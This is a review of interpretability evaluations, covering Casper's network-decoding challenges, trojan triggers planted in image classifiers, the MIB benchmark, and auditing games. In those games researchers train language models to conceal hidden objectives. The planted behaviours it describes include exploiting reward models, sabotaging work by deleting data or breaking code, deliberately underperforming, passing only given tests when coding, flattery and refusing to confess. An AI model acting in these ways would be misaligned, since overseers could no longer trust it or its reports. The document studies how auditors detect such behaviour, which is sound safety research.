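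These forecasters appear to have been too cautious, but the evidence is limited. Events they called 80% likely happened more than 90% of the time, and none of the events they called unlikely happened. However, the 26 forecasts cover only 17 different questions, and Casper, who made ten of the forecasts, may have been lucky. If his probabilities were exactly right and the events were independent, he would have had a 25% chance of getting all ten on the right side of 50%.

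Leaving out the unclear questions also makes forecasters look more accurate, because results far from the threshold are the easiest to score and usually easier to predict. In the maze regression, counting the six dropped distances as misses turned one person's good score into a bad one. The emergent misalignment survey has the opposite bias, because the researchers already knew that their result was strange.

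## Recovering a program that someone else put into a network

A year before he scored Anthropic's paper on sparse autoencoders, Casper set up a test in which researchers couldn't choose examples that suited their tools. He made up a rule for sorting inputs into two groups, labelled a set of inputs with it, and trained a network on the labels. He then published the network but kept the rule secret, and solvers had to work out the rule by examining the network.

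In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023), Casper criticised the field for "streetlight interpretability", which means studying networks and tasks that are easy to explain. A researcher who explains how a network adds numbers already knows what addition is, and can drop the project without reporting it if the network is too hard to explain. Success then shows only that the tools work on some networks. When someone else chooses the problem and announces it publicly, people can see failures as well as successes. The problem may still not be typical, because the organiser's choice may also be unusual.

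Casper posted two challenges in February 2023, one about images and one about pairs of numbers. Solvers could use any technique, but to win they had to explain the network's mechanism and give evidence for the explanation. The prize for each was a $750 donation to charity.

### A classifier of handwritten digits

The image challenge used MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Casper's rule labelled about half of them 1 and the rest 0. He trained a small convolutional network on these labels, and it got 95.58% of the test images right. Solvers received the network and the images but not the labels. As hints, he told them the accuracy, said the rule could be stated in one sentence, and showed them a picture of a handwritten "1".

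Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn attempted both challenges at a hackathon and described their work in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* (2023). They started from the network's last layer before the output, which has 200 neurons. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, and plotted every image along the top two directions. The points formed a V, with images that the network labelled 0 at the corner and images that it labelled 1 along the two arms.

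To find out what the arms represented, they used feature visualisation, which computes an artificial image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible. For many neurons, this image was either a rough "1" or its photographic negative, and the two groups of neurons pushed images along different arms. The hint picture was the furthest point on one arm. When they inverted the picture and fed it to the network, it lined up with the other arm.

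The researchers found a formula by trial and error. It multiplies each pixel of an image by the value of the matching pixel in the hint picture minus 0.5, then adds up the results. If the sum falls in a middle band, the label is 0, and otherwise it is 1. The formula's labels matched the network's on 96.2% of images.

Casper had actually used a distance, the sum of the absolute differences between an image's pixels and those of the hint picture. Images at a middling distance got a 0, and very close or very distant ones got a 1. The two rules look different but are almost the same. If *x* is a pixel of the image, between 0 and 1, and *c* is the matching pixel of the hint picture, then whenever *c* is pure black or pure white (0 or 1),

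|*x* − *c*| = *c* − 2*x*(*c* − 0.5)

Over the whole picture, the distance therefore equals a constant minus twice the solvers' sum, so a middle band of distances corresponds to a middle band of sums. The two rules differ only where the hint picture is grey, mostly at the edges of the pen stroke. Casper confirmed the answer.

The solvers also predicted what would happen when they altered the network. They had sorted the neurons into 48 that detect the "1", 31 that detect its negative, and 121 that do nothing. They expected that setting a group of detectors to zero would switch it off, but the negative-detectors' inactive level was below zero, so setting them to zero pushed nearly every image towards the label 1. They next removed a group by setting each of its neurons to that neuron's lowest value in the data. For images resembling the negative, removing the negative-detectors this way cut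 agreement with the original network to 50%, which is chance, while removing the "1"-detectors changed almost nothing. The reverse held for images resembling the "1".

The last check was causal scrubbing, which replaces each activation with one from a different input that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is complete, these swaps won't change the output. Between 93% and 94% of the labels stayed the same.

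Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability, and the explanation does seem right. But the tools may not have been necessary, because another entrant found the rule using the hint picture and experimenting on the network without looking inside it. Casper regretted giving the hint, though he was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without it.

### A transformer that sorts pairs of numbers

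The other network was a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the design behind language models. It received two whole numbers, *x* and *y*, each from 0 to 112, and answered 0 or 1. Casper trained it on half of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it labelled 98.6% of all pairs correctly. Solvers got a chart of the correct label and the network's label for every pair, so the only secret was the program that produced the correct ones:

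1. Start with *z* = 0.
2. If *x*² < 200√*y*, add 3 to *z*.
3. If *y*² < 600√*x*, subtract 2.
4. Round *x*^1.5 down, take the remainder after dividing by 8, subtract 5, and add the result to *z*.
5. If *x* + *y* < 133 and *z* is below −3, add 5.5.
6. Answer 0 if *z* is negative and 1 otherwise.

When *x* = 30, step 4 contributes −1 for every *y*, because 30^1.5 rounds down to 164, which leaves a remainder of 4. At *y* = 20, step 3 applies but step 2 does not, because 900 is more than 894, so *z* is −3 and the answer is 0. At *y* = 21, step 2 also applies, which raises *z* to 0, and the answer is 1. On the chart, which has one row for each *x*, step 4 produces irregular horizontal bars, and the inequalities produce curves and a diagonal edge.

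Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's second post, also titled *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* (2023), begins with the transformer's attention mechanism, which controls how much information each position in the input takes from the others. They froze it at its average setting, and 92.9% of the network's answers stayed the same. With attention frozen, the network's internal state is just a fixed list of numbers for *x* plus another for *y*. Only two directions in that state mattered much, which gave them a compact description. The network answers 1 when

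*a*(*x*) + *b*(*y*) > *s* and *c*(*x*) + *d*(*y*) > *t*

Here *s* and *t* are thresholds, and *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are four lists with one stored number for each possible input. The rest of the network does little more than compute the "and". Nothing in it computes a square root or a remainder. The solvers concluded that the network had memorized the shapes on the chart, and that nobody could feasibly read the program from it.

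Each solution took them about 24 working hours, plus a few days for interventions and writing. They had first tried several other analyses, including studies of attention patterns and individual neurons, and left them out of the write-up. Both solutions were public by the end of May. Casper had expected the challenges to last longer, and several other people who tried them told him they were stuck.

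### A mechanism without the program

Casper declared the number challenge solved "with an asterisk", because the task had been to recover the program. He thought there was little room for a better solution, but took the outcome as evidence against the common hope that trained networks contain neat programs that researchers can find. If a network instead fills in answers from nearby examples, people may understand it thoroughly without learning anything about the rule behind the data. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn didn't see this as a loss, because they had wanted to know what the network was doing and did not expect the original program to help them predict its behaviour better.

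Their own figures suggest that it would:

| Way of predicting the network's answer | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|
| Casper's program | 98.6% |
| The four stored lists and two thresholds | 91.5% |
| The same two thresholds, applied to the network's real internal state | 97.4% |

When given only *x* and *y*, the recovered mechanism has about six times the error rate of the program. It is more accurate when it is given the network's real internal state, but then making the prediction requires running most of the network.

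The program can't be used to predict what happens when somebody alters the network, because many different mechanisms could produce the same answers. The solvers could make such predictions from their description. For example, they used it to predict where the answers would flip when they added a random list of numbers to the internal state. The predictions were right for small additions but quickly went wrong for large ones. The solvers also predicted that the pairs the network got wrong with frozen attention would lie close to one of the two thresholds, and a plot largely matched this.

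A later solver doubted that the network had only memorised shapes. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge 2* (2023), which took about a month's work, describes an algorithm that treats each value of *x* as a row of the chart. A row can be all 0, all 1, or change once or twice along its length. It proposes that the network encodes each row's pattern and roughly where it changes, then builds the row by adding simple pieces, such as one that pushes the right-hand part towards 0. Four hand-picked neurons out of 1,024, with the others set to zero, reproduced 98.7% of the network's answers. Attention also mattered more than Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had expected. When the solver froze all but two of the attention mechanism's eight parts, agreement rose from 92.9% to 98.9%.

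Casper had already published the program by then, and this solver drew the program's curves on the charts while looking for patterns. The post is therefore weaker evidence that anyone could have discovered the structure without knowing the program. The solver also built a transformer by hand that labels every pair correctly in a similar way, but admits that this doesn't prove the trained network works like that.

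The accounts disagree about how orderly the mechanism is, but in both the network stores something separately for each *x*. This was probably enough, because training on half the pairs showed it each *x* with about 56 values of *y*, from which it could learn what a row looks like without calculating *x*^1.5. A curve is harder because the network has to place a boundary exactly between pairs it may not have seen. This could explain why the network learned the irregular bars well and made its mistakes near the curves, which puzzled Casper. Consistent with this explanation, the later solver found no mistakes in rows of a single colour and the most in rows that change colour twice.

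A network's mechanism can therefore differ from the program, even when the network is right 98.6% of the time. Failure to recover the program here reflects what the network learned at least as much as the quality of the tools. An organiser can avoid the problem by compiling the program directly into the weights, but Casper wanted an imperfect network because engineers have to work with imperfect ones. In *Mech Interp Puzzles*, the research group Bau Lab avoids the problem by telling solvers the task. It might tell them that a small network counts the distinct symbols in a list of ten, and they have to find out how. The monthly puzzles paused for the summer of 2026, and the next one is due in September.

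### Planted triggers in image networks

Casper's next test was a more practical problem, finding trojans in a larger network. A trojan is a planted flaw that makes a network give a particular wrong answer whenever its input contains a certain trigger. Someone who identifies the trigger can predict how the network will respond to new images that contain it, so Casper counts finding trojans as a test of prediction.

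In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in ResNet50, a standard classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Four were triggered by a small patch pasted onto the image. For example, a smiley emoji made the network label a picture "bullfrog". Four were triggered by a visual style, such as the texture of elephant skin, and four by an ordinary object in the photograph, such as a fork, which made the network label it "cicada". The patches and styles worked on 82% to 100% of test images, and the objects on only 31% to 43%.

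They then tested nine methods that generate images from scratch to push the network towards a chosen label. If a fork makes the network label an image "cicada", the generated images that most strongly produce that label may look like forks. For each trojan, people saw ten such images and picked the trigger from eight options. A separate group of 100 people tested each method, and another 100 tested all nine combined. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and people using the best single method were right 49% of the time. The combination scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. No method helped people to find the style triggers.

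The team also tested 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image that influenced the network's answer. Their task was easier because the images already contained a patch, which the tools only had to highlight. Most still struggled to beat a simple program that finds edges.

In a competition that ran from September 2023 to March 2024, entrants tried to beat the 49% record and to identify four more trojans that the organisers kept secret. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that one of the four featured entries set a new record, but that style triggers remained hard to identify. All the secret triggers were ordinary objects. The rules, published in MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, allowed one guess per trojan, so identifying the secret trojans was closer to making a forecast than most discovery challenges are.

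| Entry | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|
| Yun and others | 4 of 4 |
| Nicolson | 4 of 4 |
| Moore and others | 3 of 4 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | 3 of 4 |
| Nguyen | 1 of 4 |

The experts did much better than the crowd, even though they had no options to choose from. But both entries with full marks compared the network with a clean one that had no trojans. Nicolson's method ranked words by how much more they affected the trojaned network than the clean one. Someone inspecting a real system for unknown flaws may have no clean version to compare it with. Planted trojans may also be easier to find than natural faults because, according to the 2023 paper, networks tend to learn them very strongly. Researchers have since planted hidden behaviours in language models for auditors to find.

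### A benchmark for methods

Competitions like these measure what a few people can do with a tool, while the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), scores the methods themselves. It uses four tasks: completing sentences with the right name, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions, and school science questions. The tasks are run on four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. Nobody planted a program in these models, only in one small extra network, so MIB can't compare most answers with a known truth. It scores them by what happens when the network is altered.

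In its circuit track, a method has to find the components, and the connections between them, that matter most for a task. Such a subset is known as a circuit. The benchmark leaves the circuit alone and overwrites everything else with activations from a similar prompt that has a different correct answer. If the circuit really does the work, the model should still give the original answer. Let *m* be how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the other one. The faithfulness of a circuit *C* in a network *N* is

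*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

where *m*(∅) is the preference when the benchmark has overwritten everything. Suppose the intact network prefers the original answer by 4 points, the fully overwritten one prefers the other answer by 4, and the circuit brings the preference back to +2. Then *f* = (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75.

A bigger circuit will usually score higher, so the benchmark measures *f* at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and combines the results in two ways:

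CPR = ∫ *f*(*C*ₖ) d*k*  and  CMD = ∫ |1 − *f*(*C*ₖ)| d*k*

Here *k* is the share of the network's connections that the circuit includes, from 0 to 1. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when circuits do the task well. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower when circuits behave like the whole network, and 0 is perfect. If a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer, its *f* can be above 1, which improves CPR but worsens CMD. In both formulas, circuits with more than a fifth of the connections make up 80% of the range, so small circuits, the ones a person might be able to understand, carry little weight.

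The extra network was trained to contain a known circuit for the name-completion task. The benchmark can therefore use AUROC to measure directly how well a method ranks the circuit's connections above the others.

The other track is about causal variables, which are intermediate quantities in a proposed account of how the model does a task, such as whether to carry a 1 in addition. A method has to locate the variable in the network and isolate it from everything else in the activations. The benchmark then copies the variable's value from one prompt to another. If the model is working out 12 + 9 and receives "no carry" from a different sum, the proposed account predicts that it will answer 11 instead of 21. But someone has to think of the variable first, so a high score doesn't show that a method could discover an unknown one.

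The best method in this track was distributed alignment search, which learns which directions to transplant by training on examples of the variable it is looking for. This training gives it an advantage, but can't explain why SAE features were no better than the network's ordinary neurons. In the circuit track, the best methods either estimated each component's effect on the answer or learned which components they could remove.

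BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, based a public contest on MIB. Its *Shared Task* (2025) invited entries from May to August 2025, and the organisers scored them on test data that entrants couldn't see. Few teams entered. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists three teams with eight methods in total in the circuit track, and one team with two methods in the causal-variable track.

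The organisers report "notable gains" in finding circuits, partly from combining methods. For example, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, tried taking the average, highest or lowest of the scores that different methods gave each connection. In the causal-variable track, the gains came from projecting activations onto a few dimensions and from non-linear transformations. Only one team entered that track, so the result depends heavily on its choices. The organisers kept the leaderboard open after the workshop.

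Martian, an interpretability company, has offered a $1 million prize with a broader aim. The prize has no secret answer, and Martian will judge papers by how much progress they could make towards explanations that generalise, are useful and complete, and scale to large models, with a focus on models that write code. It wants benchmarks to compare interpretability methods with simple alternatives such as prompting and retraining, and not only with one another, because a method can beat other weak methods and still be useless. One test it suggests is to plant secret knowledge in a model and see whether a tool can recover it.

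## Finding a hidden behaviour in a language model

Someone who finds a trojan in an image classifier can predict which photographs the classifier will mislabel. An auditing game poses a similar problem with a language model. One team trains the model to have an unusual behaviour and not to reveal it. Auditors who know nothing about the training then investigate the model and try to identify the behaviour. Researchers call the trained model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

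Auditing games test whether researchers can discover a model's hidden behaviour, so a win is weaker evidence that they can predict results than a correct forecast is. But an auditor who has correctly described the behaviour can use that description to make predictions. For example, an auditor who has worked out that a model praises only Anthropic's researchers can predict how it will respond to the next researcher. The games also let researchers compare black-box tools, which need only the model's text, with white-box tools, which read or alter its activations.

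### Four teams and one hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known game with human players. The hidden objective concerned reward models, networks that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters. Reward models make mistakes that a chatbot can learn to exploit.

The organisers trained a language model on invented documents about mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them, whatever the dish. They then trained the model to exploit some of these mistakes but not others. It also exploited the others, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models and not just a list of habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal this aim.

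Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had acquired it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective, the fastest in about 90 minutes. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it. The successful teams' methods included SAE features, prompts designed to draw out the behaviour, and searches of the training data.

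Three teams had both the model's weights and its training data, and no team had only one of the two, so the game can't show how much of the success depended on access to the model's internals. The data included the invented documents, so anyone who searched it for the right words could read about the reward models' supposed mistakes. Later papers still often cite the game as a success for interpretability. For example, *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) says that teams identified the objective "by inspecting activating features".

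One failed team is also weak evidence that conversation alone is not enough. A game run by Taylor and colleagues (2025), about models that deliberately underperform on tests, adds a little more evidence. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that black-box access was insufficient in that game too. It also points out that human games are hard to repeat, because people cannot search blind for a behaviour they already know about.

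### An audit with stated probabilities

Auditors in these games usually name a behaviour without saying how sure they are. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe a rare case in which a human auditor stated probabilities. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and added two benign versions as decoys. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, who does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to classify the five unlabelled models.

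He classified all five models correctly. He put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Every saboteur ranked above every benign model, so his AUROC was 1. His Brier score was at most about 0.10, and nearly all of that possible error comes from the benign models, which had behaved badly enough in some transcripts to worry him.

On its own, the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had produced incriminating transcripts for the other two, but they did not stand out in summaries and averages over thousands of conversations. Bowman found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour.

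He used no white-box tools, so his result is a baseline for such tools to beat. It is probably higher than it would be if the saboteurs had been trained to hide what they did. Five models are also too few to measure anyone's calibration. Anthropic has nevertheless cited its audits as evidence in a report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

### Three kinds of secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) used AI auditors, which let them run thousands of trials. They trained three kinds of model to act on a secret without stating it. The first gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold". The second follows an encoded instruction, such as one to answer in the style of a telegram. The third answers as if it had been told whether the user is a man or a woman.

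The auditor was a small language model that saw a single exchange with the secret-keeper, plus the output of one tool. The white-box tools took activations from a middle layer of the secret-keeper and turned them into words:

- The logit lens treats the activations as if they came from the last layer, and lists the words that the model would be about to write.
- Embedding similarity lists the words whose stored representations most resemble the activations.
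- An SAE supplies either the written descriptions of the active features or the words closest to them.

The table shows the auditor's scores when the secret-keeper was answering ordinary questions. The scores for the word and the user's gender are the percentage of correct guesses. The scores for the instruction measure how close the best of five guesses came, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What the auditor received | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
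|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange alone | 42.1 | 23.7 | 51.8 |
| With logit lens | 84.0 | 18.5 | 68.2 |
| With embedding similarity | 85.1 | 48.8 | 55.7 |
| With words from SAE features | 84.7 | 35.0 | 57.6 |
| With descriptions of SAE features | 62.4 | 19.9 | 85.4 |
| Best of the four tools, applied to the original model | 29.9 | 27.4 | 51.5 |

The bottom row is a good control. Cywiński and colleagues applied the same tools to the model as it was before they gave it a secret, and the auditor did about as well as with the exchange alone, or worse. The uplift therefore comes from information in the secret-keeper's activations, not from simply giving the auditor more text.

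How much a tool helps also depends heavily on how well it suits the secret. Descriptions of SAE features added 34 points to the score for gender and 20 for the word, but lowered the score for the instruction. The logit lens doubled the score for the word and also lowered it for the instruction. The auditor knew what kind of secret to look for. Someone auditing an ordinary model would not know this, and neither would the person choosing the tool.

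White-box tools compared less favourably with black-box ones when the auditor asked about the secret directly. The black-box methods get the model to write something other than a normal reply. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the answer, such as "My secret is", and the model continues. In user sampling, which comes from Marks and colleagues, the model writes the user's next message.

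| Direct questions | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange alone | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Best white-box tool for that secret | 4.1 | 52.2 | 87.0 |
| Prefilling | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| User sampling | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

Almost no method recovered the secret word. White-box tools can only find what a model is computing at the time, and Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, in which case its activations may contain no trace of it.

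### Fifty-six models and one agent

AuditBench tests many more behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 in Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with publicly available weights. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in a particular context. One of these is a slight preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on chat transcripts that demonstrated it or on invented documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess, because many would otherwise have revealed the behaviour. They used a weaker and a stronger method for this, which makes four versions of each behaviour and 56 models in all. According to their summary of the work, before this second step the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained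 on transcripts on 9%.

The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work it submitted ten guesses, and another model counted the audit as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. Ten guesses are enough for an agent to succeed sometimes without investigating anything. If it always listed flattery, self-promotion and agreeing with users' mistakes, it would match three of the 14 planted behaviours, or 21%.

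| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or plain text completion, operated by the agent | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, an automated behavioural tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |

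The three best tools are all black-box. They use the same methods as the second row, but a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts and runs them all at once, so the agent only has to read the results.

The five white-box tools were two kinds of steering, SAE features, the logit lens, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On document-trained models given the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On transcript-trained models given the same weaker training, the rate stayed at about 34%. With the stronger training, the white-box tools lowered the rate by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on transcript-trained models. The agent did worst overall on transcript-trained models with the stronger training, where its average success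 rate was 22.2% and no tool of any kind raised it by more than 2.1 points.

Results on individual models can look much better than these averages. One model's hidden behaviour is scepticism towards regulation when a conversation turns to a particular AI law. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 audits of this model by chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features, which pointed to AI governance and criticism of governments. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, but in 15 with each of two black-box tools with a helper. This model was one of twelve that the team used to develop its tools, including to choose the filter for SAE features, so the tools may work less well on models they were not tuned on.

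No white-box tool helped the agent find another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. With user sampling and a helper, the agent found it in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 audits of another. When the models generated the user's side of the conversation, they produced users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent checked whether these users got special treatment.

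### When a good tool does not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent and found that some tools that produced useful evidence on their own did not help the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent often didn't use the tool properly. In two-thirds of the audits that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. When the agent operated the tool itself, it succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviours that the version with a helper found reliably. When it could prefill answers, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway.

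Tools also distracted the agent. When it had Petri's summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often. It got better at finding a model that defers to mistaken users (41 of 64 audits, up from 17) but worse at finding one that cares strongly about animal welfare (37 of 64, down from 60). Steering towards honesty made the target claim faults it didn't have, and the agent investigated them.

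In other cases the agent had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it, or none. For example, one model cheats on impossible coding problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The SAE had a feature labelled as being about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating.

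Hindsight could explain part of the gap. In one of the two tests without an agent, a language model had to guess the behaviour from the tool's output, but in the other, a judge that already knew the behaviour decided whether the output pointed to it. A feature about programming formats is an obvious clue to a judge that knows about the cheating, but an investigator has to pick it out of a long list of things that might matter. A researcher using the tool to make a forecast would be in the investigator's position.

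Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent might do better. It's hard to say whether people would do better than this agent. Explanations helped Hong and Roth's AI judges far more than they helped the human volunteers, but this agent often gained nothing from tools whose output contained the answer.

### Traces of narrow training

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find because researchers normally plant them by narrow fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little more on a small set of texts about one topic. Minder, Dumas and colleagues examined 33 such models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) and found signs of the training even when the models processed unrelated text.

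They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference between the two versions' activations on the first five tokens (words or parts of words) of each text. They then turned this difference into words, and also steered the model with it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary", and the steered model answered a request for a joke about a barista with something like a cake recipe. Depending on the type of model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training.

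An agent based on GPT-5 used these results to guess what each model's training had been about, and a grader scored each guess from 1 to 5. A score of 2 generally means the agent identified the broad topic, while a 4 or 5 requires specific details.

| What the agent had | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
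| No activation differences, 50 questions to the models | 39% | 1% |

This is a much larger improvement than any white-box tool achieved in AuditBench. One likely reason is that the agent could compare the model with its original version, which none of AuditBench's white-box tools did. The two perfect scores in Casper's competition for finding trojans also came from comparing the network with a clean one. An auditor of a new commercial model may have no comparable earlier version that lacks the behaviour.

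Minder and colleagues think the traces are a kind of overfitting. All the training texts share a topic, so the model can predict them better by always representing that topic. They tested this on three models by removing the difference from the activations. All three got worse at predicting their training texts, and two got better at predicting unrelated text, as the explanation implies. The third got slightly worse at predicting unrelated text, but by no more than when they removed a random difference.

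The traces were strong enough to remain visible when the team compared a model with a planted behaviour to a version from before any chat training. But the broad training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot left little or no trace. So a tool that scores 91% on narrowly trained models might find nothing after the kind of training that companies do in practice.

In the team's experiments, mixing unrelated text into the training data greatly weakened the traces, though some models then learned the planted facts less well. Cywiński and colleagues had already seen white-box tools perform unrealistically well in the first draft of their paper, where the secret-word models were trained without unrelated chat. They retrained the models with ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-keeping data and ran the experiments again. The white-box scores reported above for the secret word, including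 the 4.1% on direct questions, come from the retrained models.

### The same behaviour, trained in differently

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters when the behaviour stays the same. They planted three harmless behaviours in small models of about a billion parameters: belief in eight false claims about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turns to military matters. They trained 61 models in all, using seven training methods and two base models.

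A model that shows its behaviour more often is easier to catch, so the researchers adjusted the training until models trained to have the same behaviour showed it about equally often, mostly within 6 percentage points. An AI investigator that read only the models' ordinary answers could almost never name the behaviour, and the researchers dropped one group of models for which it could. Any remaining difference in how well white-box tools worked should therefore come mainly from how the behaviour was trained into the model.

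With an activation oracle, an AI investigator correctly identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time on average. The team then trained 96 more models on the outputs of other models that had the behaviours. These models showed the behaviours about as often, but the investigator's accuracy on them was only 16.3%. Its accuracy was 10.8% on models for which the team had mixed the behaviour into the normal chat training. Of the team's methods, this is probably the closest to how a behaviour would arise by accident.

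No simple rule predicted which models' hidden behaviours would be easy to find. The ranking of the training methods changed between behaviours, and sometimes between the two base models. Replacing the training texts for the submarine habit with newly generated ones made the habit harder to find. Shuffling the training data made little difference, at least for the baking facts, so the variation isn't just noise.

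Mixing in unrelated data didn't have the reliable effect that Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it clearly lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and left it about the same in four. The two teams used different models and tools, which may explain the disagreement. Either way, diluting the training data isn't enough to make a benchmark realistic.

SAEs gave so little usable signal on these models that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results. The other tools generally did better when they could compare a model with its original version. These models are too small to show much about large ones, and the behaviours are simple. But models trained in different ways gave very different results even though they behaved almost identically, so a success rate from a single training method can't be taken as a property of the tool.

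### What a planted answer is good for

Researchers continue to plant behaviours despite these problems because they can't be certain what an auditor should find in a model otherwise. If an auditor finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model, there may be nothing to find, or the auditor may have missed it. If the auditor reports a problem, there is no known answer to check it against. Cywiński and colleagues describe a known truth as central to validating audits, and Minder and colleagues remain optimistic about planted behaviours if researchers make them harder to find and more realistic.

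Organisers know which behaviour they planted, which is a good reason to use planted behaviours, but they don't know everything else that the training did. After their first round of experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues discovered that many of their models had accidentally been trained to sometimes continue past the end of an answer and write a reply from an imaginary user. A search of 11,060 audit transcripts found this in about a fifth of them. The cause was an error in the data for the stronger training against confession. An agent that reported the imaginary users in those experiments would have received no credit, even though the report was correct. The team corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment.

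Knowing for certain what the hidden behaviour is also helps only to the extent that the planted behaviour is typical. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models that were trained by many methods but show the behaviour equally strongly. *AuditBench* varies the training but does not equalise the strength. *How to train your model organism* (2026) scores planted models on several signs of realism as well as on the target behaviour. These scores correlate with how the models fare in audits, but the paper cautions that the relationship may not be causal, and that developers could optimise for the scores instead of for realism.

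These results don't show how well a tool would find a behaviour that nobody planted, and the same kinds of tool have done poorly when researchers tried them on such behaviours. But if a white-box tool can't beat a varied set of prompts at finding a planted behaviour, where the conditions probably favour the tool, there is little reason to think it would beat them at finding an unplanted one.

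## Predicting from the label of a single feature

Several auditing tools give the auditor a list of SAE features, each with a short label such as "mentions of bridges". An auditor who trusts this label can predict that the feature will be active only when a text mentions a bridge, and that the model will write more about bridges if someone increases the feature's activation. Either prediction can fail while the other holds, because whoever writes the label normally looks only at the texts that activate the feature, not at how the feature affects the model's output.

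### Guessing which image excites a unit

In the earliest careful tests of the first prediction, people made predictions about image classifiers from pictures instead of written labels. The pictures were artificial images from feature visualisation, the method that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn later used on Casper's digit classifier. Supporters of the method argued that these images isolate what a unit responds to, while photographs can mislead because they also show whatever usually appears alongside it. For example, dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces.

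*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well people can predict what activates a unit in InceptionV1, an older network that sorts photographs into categories. A unit here is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image. Ten participants saw some images that activate a unit very strongly and others that activate it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The examples were either artificial images or ordinary photographs, and the researchers included the photographs only as a baseline.

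Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, then gave participants a harder task. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered a square patch in each, placed to reduce the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. The main results come from 250 online workers, 50 for each of five kinds of example.

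| Examples shown | Choosing between two photographs | Choosing between two covered patches |
|---|---|---|
| None | close to 50% | 60% |
| Artificial images | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66% to 67% |

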